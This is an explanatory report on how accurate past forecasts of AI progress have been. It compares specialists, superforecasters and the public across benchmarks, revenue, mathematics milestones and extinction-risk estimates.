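| Outcome | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (contest problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (school to postgraduate exams) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
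| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The specialists did better than the superforecasters on all four outcomes, but neither group did well. A common way to score a probability given to an event that happened is to square its distance from 1, so a lower score is better. The specialists averaged 0.58 and the superforecasters 0.82. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

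The four outcomes are only weak evidence that the specialists understood AI much better than the superforecasters. All four happened largely because language models improved quickly, so they count for little more than a single outcome. One outcome alone favours the specialists' forecasts over the superforecasters' by between 2 and 4 to 1. If the four were independent, they would favour the specialists' by about 65 to 1.

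The climate questions suggest another explanation, that specialists simply expect more progress in their own field, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Climate specialists predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters predicted $4.50. It actually cost $7.50. The specialists also predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

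Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. The median of everyone's forecasts, however, was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's.

Educated members of the public did 1.82 standard deviations worse than the median participant. Yet individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which such rules predict well.

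Forecasters had underestimated AI before. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reviews forecasts for the MATH and MMLU benchmarks that its author had commissioned from the forecasting company Hypermind. The actual first-year scores were at the far upper end of what those forecasters had thought possible. The author and other AI experts had also expected slower progress.

### Short and long timelines

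Epoch AI compared the accuracy of 421 volunteers who had forecast how AI would develop in 2025. Those who expected human-level AI after 2030 scored slightly better than those who expected it by 2030, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The median forecasts were fairly good on benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems, and worse on events outside them.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
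|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
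| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

Around the time people were answering, OpenAI's o3 model raised two of the starting scores, SWE-bench Verified to 71.7% and FrontierMath to 24%. Some forecasters therefore had less far to extrapolate.

The revenue forecast was the largest miss. An outdated starting figure explains only a little of the error. The three companies were actually earning about $6.4 billion a year by the end of 2024, and many forecasters reasoned that revenue would double or triple, but even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion. These volunteers were among the people most optimistic about AI's near-term progress, yet they expected about half of the actual revenue.

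They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' biological, chemical and nuclear danger from "medium" to "high", which it did. Many had doubted that a model could do much to help a person with basic training create such a threat.

The similar scores don't mean that short and long timelines are equally plausible. People who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores, but two people can agree on next year's scores and disagree on what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who expected AGI around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who expects it to take decades. Much of their disagreement is over whether benchmarks measure progress towards machines that can do every job, which a year of benchmark results can't settle.

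A LEAP question compares the groups' forecasts of more recent progress. The evaluation organisation METR estimates the longest software task that an AI system completes 80% of the time, measured by how many hours the task takes a human expert. In spring 2026 the longest was 1.5 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the progress that all three groups had expected by the end of the year had happened within three weeks of the survey's launch.

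### Accurate and inaccurate members of the public

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP) reports only weak correlations between its public members' accuracy in earlier studies and their answers about AI, ranging from −0.2 to 0.27 depending on the question. Even the strongest would explain only about 7% of the variation in answers.

People who forecast less accurately expected faster progress than the more accurate did on driverless cars, AI-discovered drugs, AI's electricity use and the solution of a famous mathematics problem. They expected slower progress on investment in AI and the use of AI companions.

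It also shows that a good forecasting record can fail to carry over. On the mathematics question, people with weaker records gave higher probabilities to an event that happened within about a year. They may not have had any special knowledge, since careless forecasters often give fairly high probabilities to unlikely events and seem to have foresight when one occurs.

### The mathematics forecasts

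The clearest shared error was about mathematics. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, AI researchers gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics by about 2050. In summer 2025, LEAP asked experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of these seven problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. The median expert gave a 60% chance. A quarter of the experts gave less than 30%, and a quarter gave more than 81%.

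AI solved two in 2026. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 of its AI agents had settled the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that the equations for fluid flow can break down, with some part of the fluid moving infinitely fast. The proof took the agents 88 hours, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Another model then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The agents relied heavily on a strategy that two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed.

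On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Anthropic's model Claude, which he said "far outpaced" him near the end (Golden, 2026, *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the people who maintain Lean's library of mathematics certified that the proof is correct and proves the right statement (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Several independently written programs had checked it, including two that have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof.

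The AI researchers' date was therefore about 24 years too late. LEAP's forecast is harder to judge, because an event with a 60% chance by 2040 could easily happen early. But if the chance had been the same every year, 60% by 2040 would imply about a 7% chance by September 2026. The same calculation gives about 3% for an expert who said 30% and about 12% for one who said 81%. Most experts probably thought the later years more likely, which would make all three figures lower. Both the panel's optimists and its pessimists would therefore have thought the event unlikely by 2026, even though their forecasts for 2040 seemed far apart.

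### Shared errors and gaps between groups

The researchers' mathematics forecast was 24 years too late, an error more than twice the 11-year gap in HLMI dates between researchers who studied in Asia and the rest. No published figures show how the mathematics forecast varied by region, but if the same 11-year gap applied, researchers who studied in Asia would have said about 2043 and the others about 2054. Those who studied in Asia would have been closer, but still 17 years late. Correcting the sample for the low response from Asia barely moves the HLMI date, and it would have moved the mathematics date about as little.

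In the tournament, too, the groups differed less from each other than from what happened. Specialists gave the four AI outcomes that occurred an average probability of 25%, about 15 points more than superforecasters did. The specialists' 75-point shortfall is not all error, since about a quarter of the events to which good forecasters give a 25% chance do happen. Better evidence of a shared mistake is that different people underestimated AI's abilities in different years and on different tests.

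Averaging more forecasts can't remove an error that everyone shares. Analysts could instead move every forecast earlier to correct for past underestimates, but it is hard to know by how much. Mathematics may be a special case, since a computer can check a proof and give an AI system immediate feedback, which isn't possible for nursing or management. Forecasters have also made overestimates. Epoch AI's volunteers overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified and expected about three times as many Americans to call technology the country's main problem as actually did. The evidence for earlier dates is stronger for abilities that are easy to test than for HLMI.

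### Forecasting social change

Many questions about AI concern jobs, relationships and public opinion, which social scientists might be expected to forecast best. Grossmann and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*. Starting in 2020, teams of researchers received past data on subjects such as life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias in the United States, and forecast each month of the following year. Eighty-six teams entered the first round, and 120 entered a second round six months later.

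On average, the social scientists were no more accurate than simple statistical rules or the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public. Teams tended to be more accurate if they had expertise in the subject they were forecasting, came from several disciplines, used simpler models or based their forecasts on past data.

This seems to conflict with the 2022 tournament, where the public did far worse than the specialists. This may be partly because Grossmann and colleagues compared the scientists with the public's combined forecast, and combining forecasts improves accuracy a lot. The questions also differed. Most people have some experience of how satisfied or divided their society is, but few know anything about the cost of hydrogen. Society was also unusually hard to forecast in the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic.

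The results are a reason to be cautious about economists' and policy specialists' forecasts of AI's social effects, but those forecasts may still have some value, since the social scientists' knowledge of a specific subject did help.

### Accuracy by gender, age and country

No published study appears to compare the accuracy of AI forecasts by gender, age or country. The tournament compared groups by expertise, Epoch AI compared people by their timelines, and LEAP's check sorted the public by past accuracy. It is therefore unknown whether women's forecasts of AI progress are better or worse than men's, or whether researchers who studied in Asia have been right to expect faster progress.

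LEAP could provide the first answer, because its organisers recorded the gender, age and continent of the people they sampled and reward accurate forecasts. But its expert panel may be too small to detect a modest difference. About a fifth of the experts the organisers set out to represent were women. If the same is true of the 339 on the panel, a comparison by gender would reliably detect only gaps of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. By comparison, the widest gap between groups of tournament participants was 0.18. The 1,400 members of the public would allow a more sensitive test, which could detect a gap of about 0.15 if there were equal numbers of men and women.

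Grace and colleagues' survey could also help, because it asked about many specific abilities, some of which now exist, and recorded where people studied. An analyst with the raw answers could check whether the groups that expected faster progress forecast more accurately, although a group that always expects faster progress will look skilled whenever progress is fast.

### What a good record says about extinction

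According to the Forecasting Research Institute, people's accuracy on the tournament's 38 questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks, including the risk from AI. The most accurate quarter of participants did not hold systematically different views on these risks from the least accurate quarter. A modest link between skill and risk estimates could still exist, because with only 38 questions, luck affects each person's score a good deal and would hide it.

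Forecasting extinction also takes different skills from those these questions tested. Most of the 38 questions favored people who expected little change, while extinction would be an extreme break with the past. The benchmark questions test how well someone judges the pace of AI progress. Extinction also depends on whether very capable systems would act against people and whether anyone could stop them, and a forecaster can be right about the olympiad and wrong about both.

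Waiting to see whether the extinction forecasts come true won't help much, because extinction would leave nobody to score them and survival over the next few years would be only weak evidence. The tournament's AI specialists gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the superforecasters gave 0.38%. If both groups spread that risk evenly over the 78 years, the specialists would have expected a 99.7% chance of survival to 2030 and the superforecasters 99.96%. Humanity's survival until then would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.003.

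We can learn more from intermediate events. One tournament question was whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%. If he does, the result will favour the specialists' forecast by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters' by only about 1.09 to 1. Either result will mainly be evidence about how fast AI is advancing, and disagreement about that explains only a small part of the disagreement about extinction.
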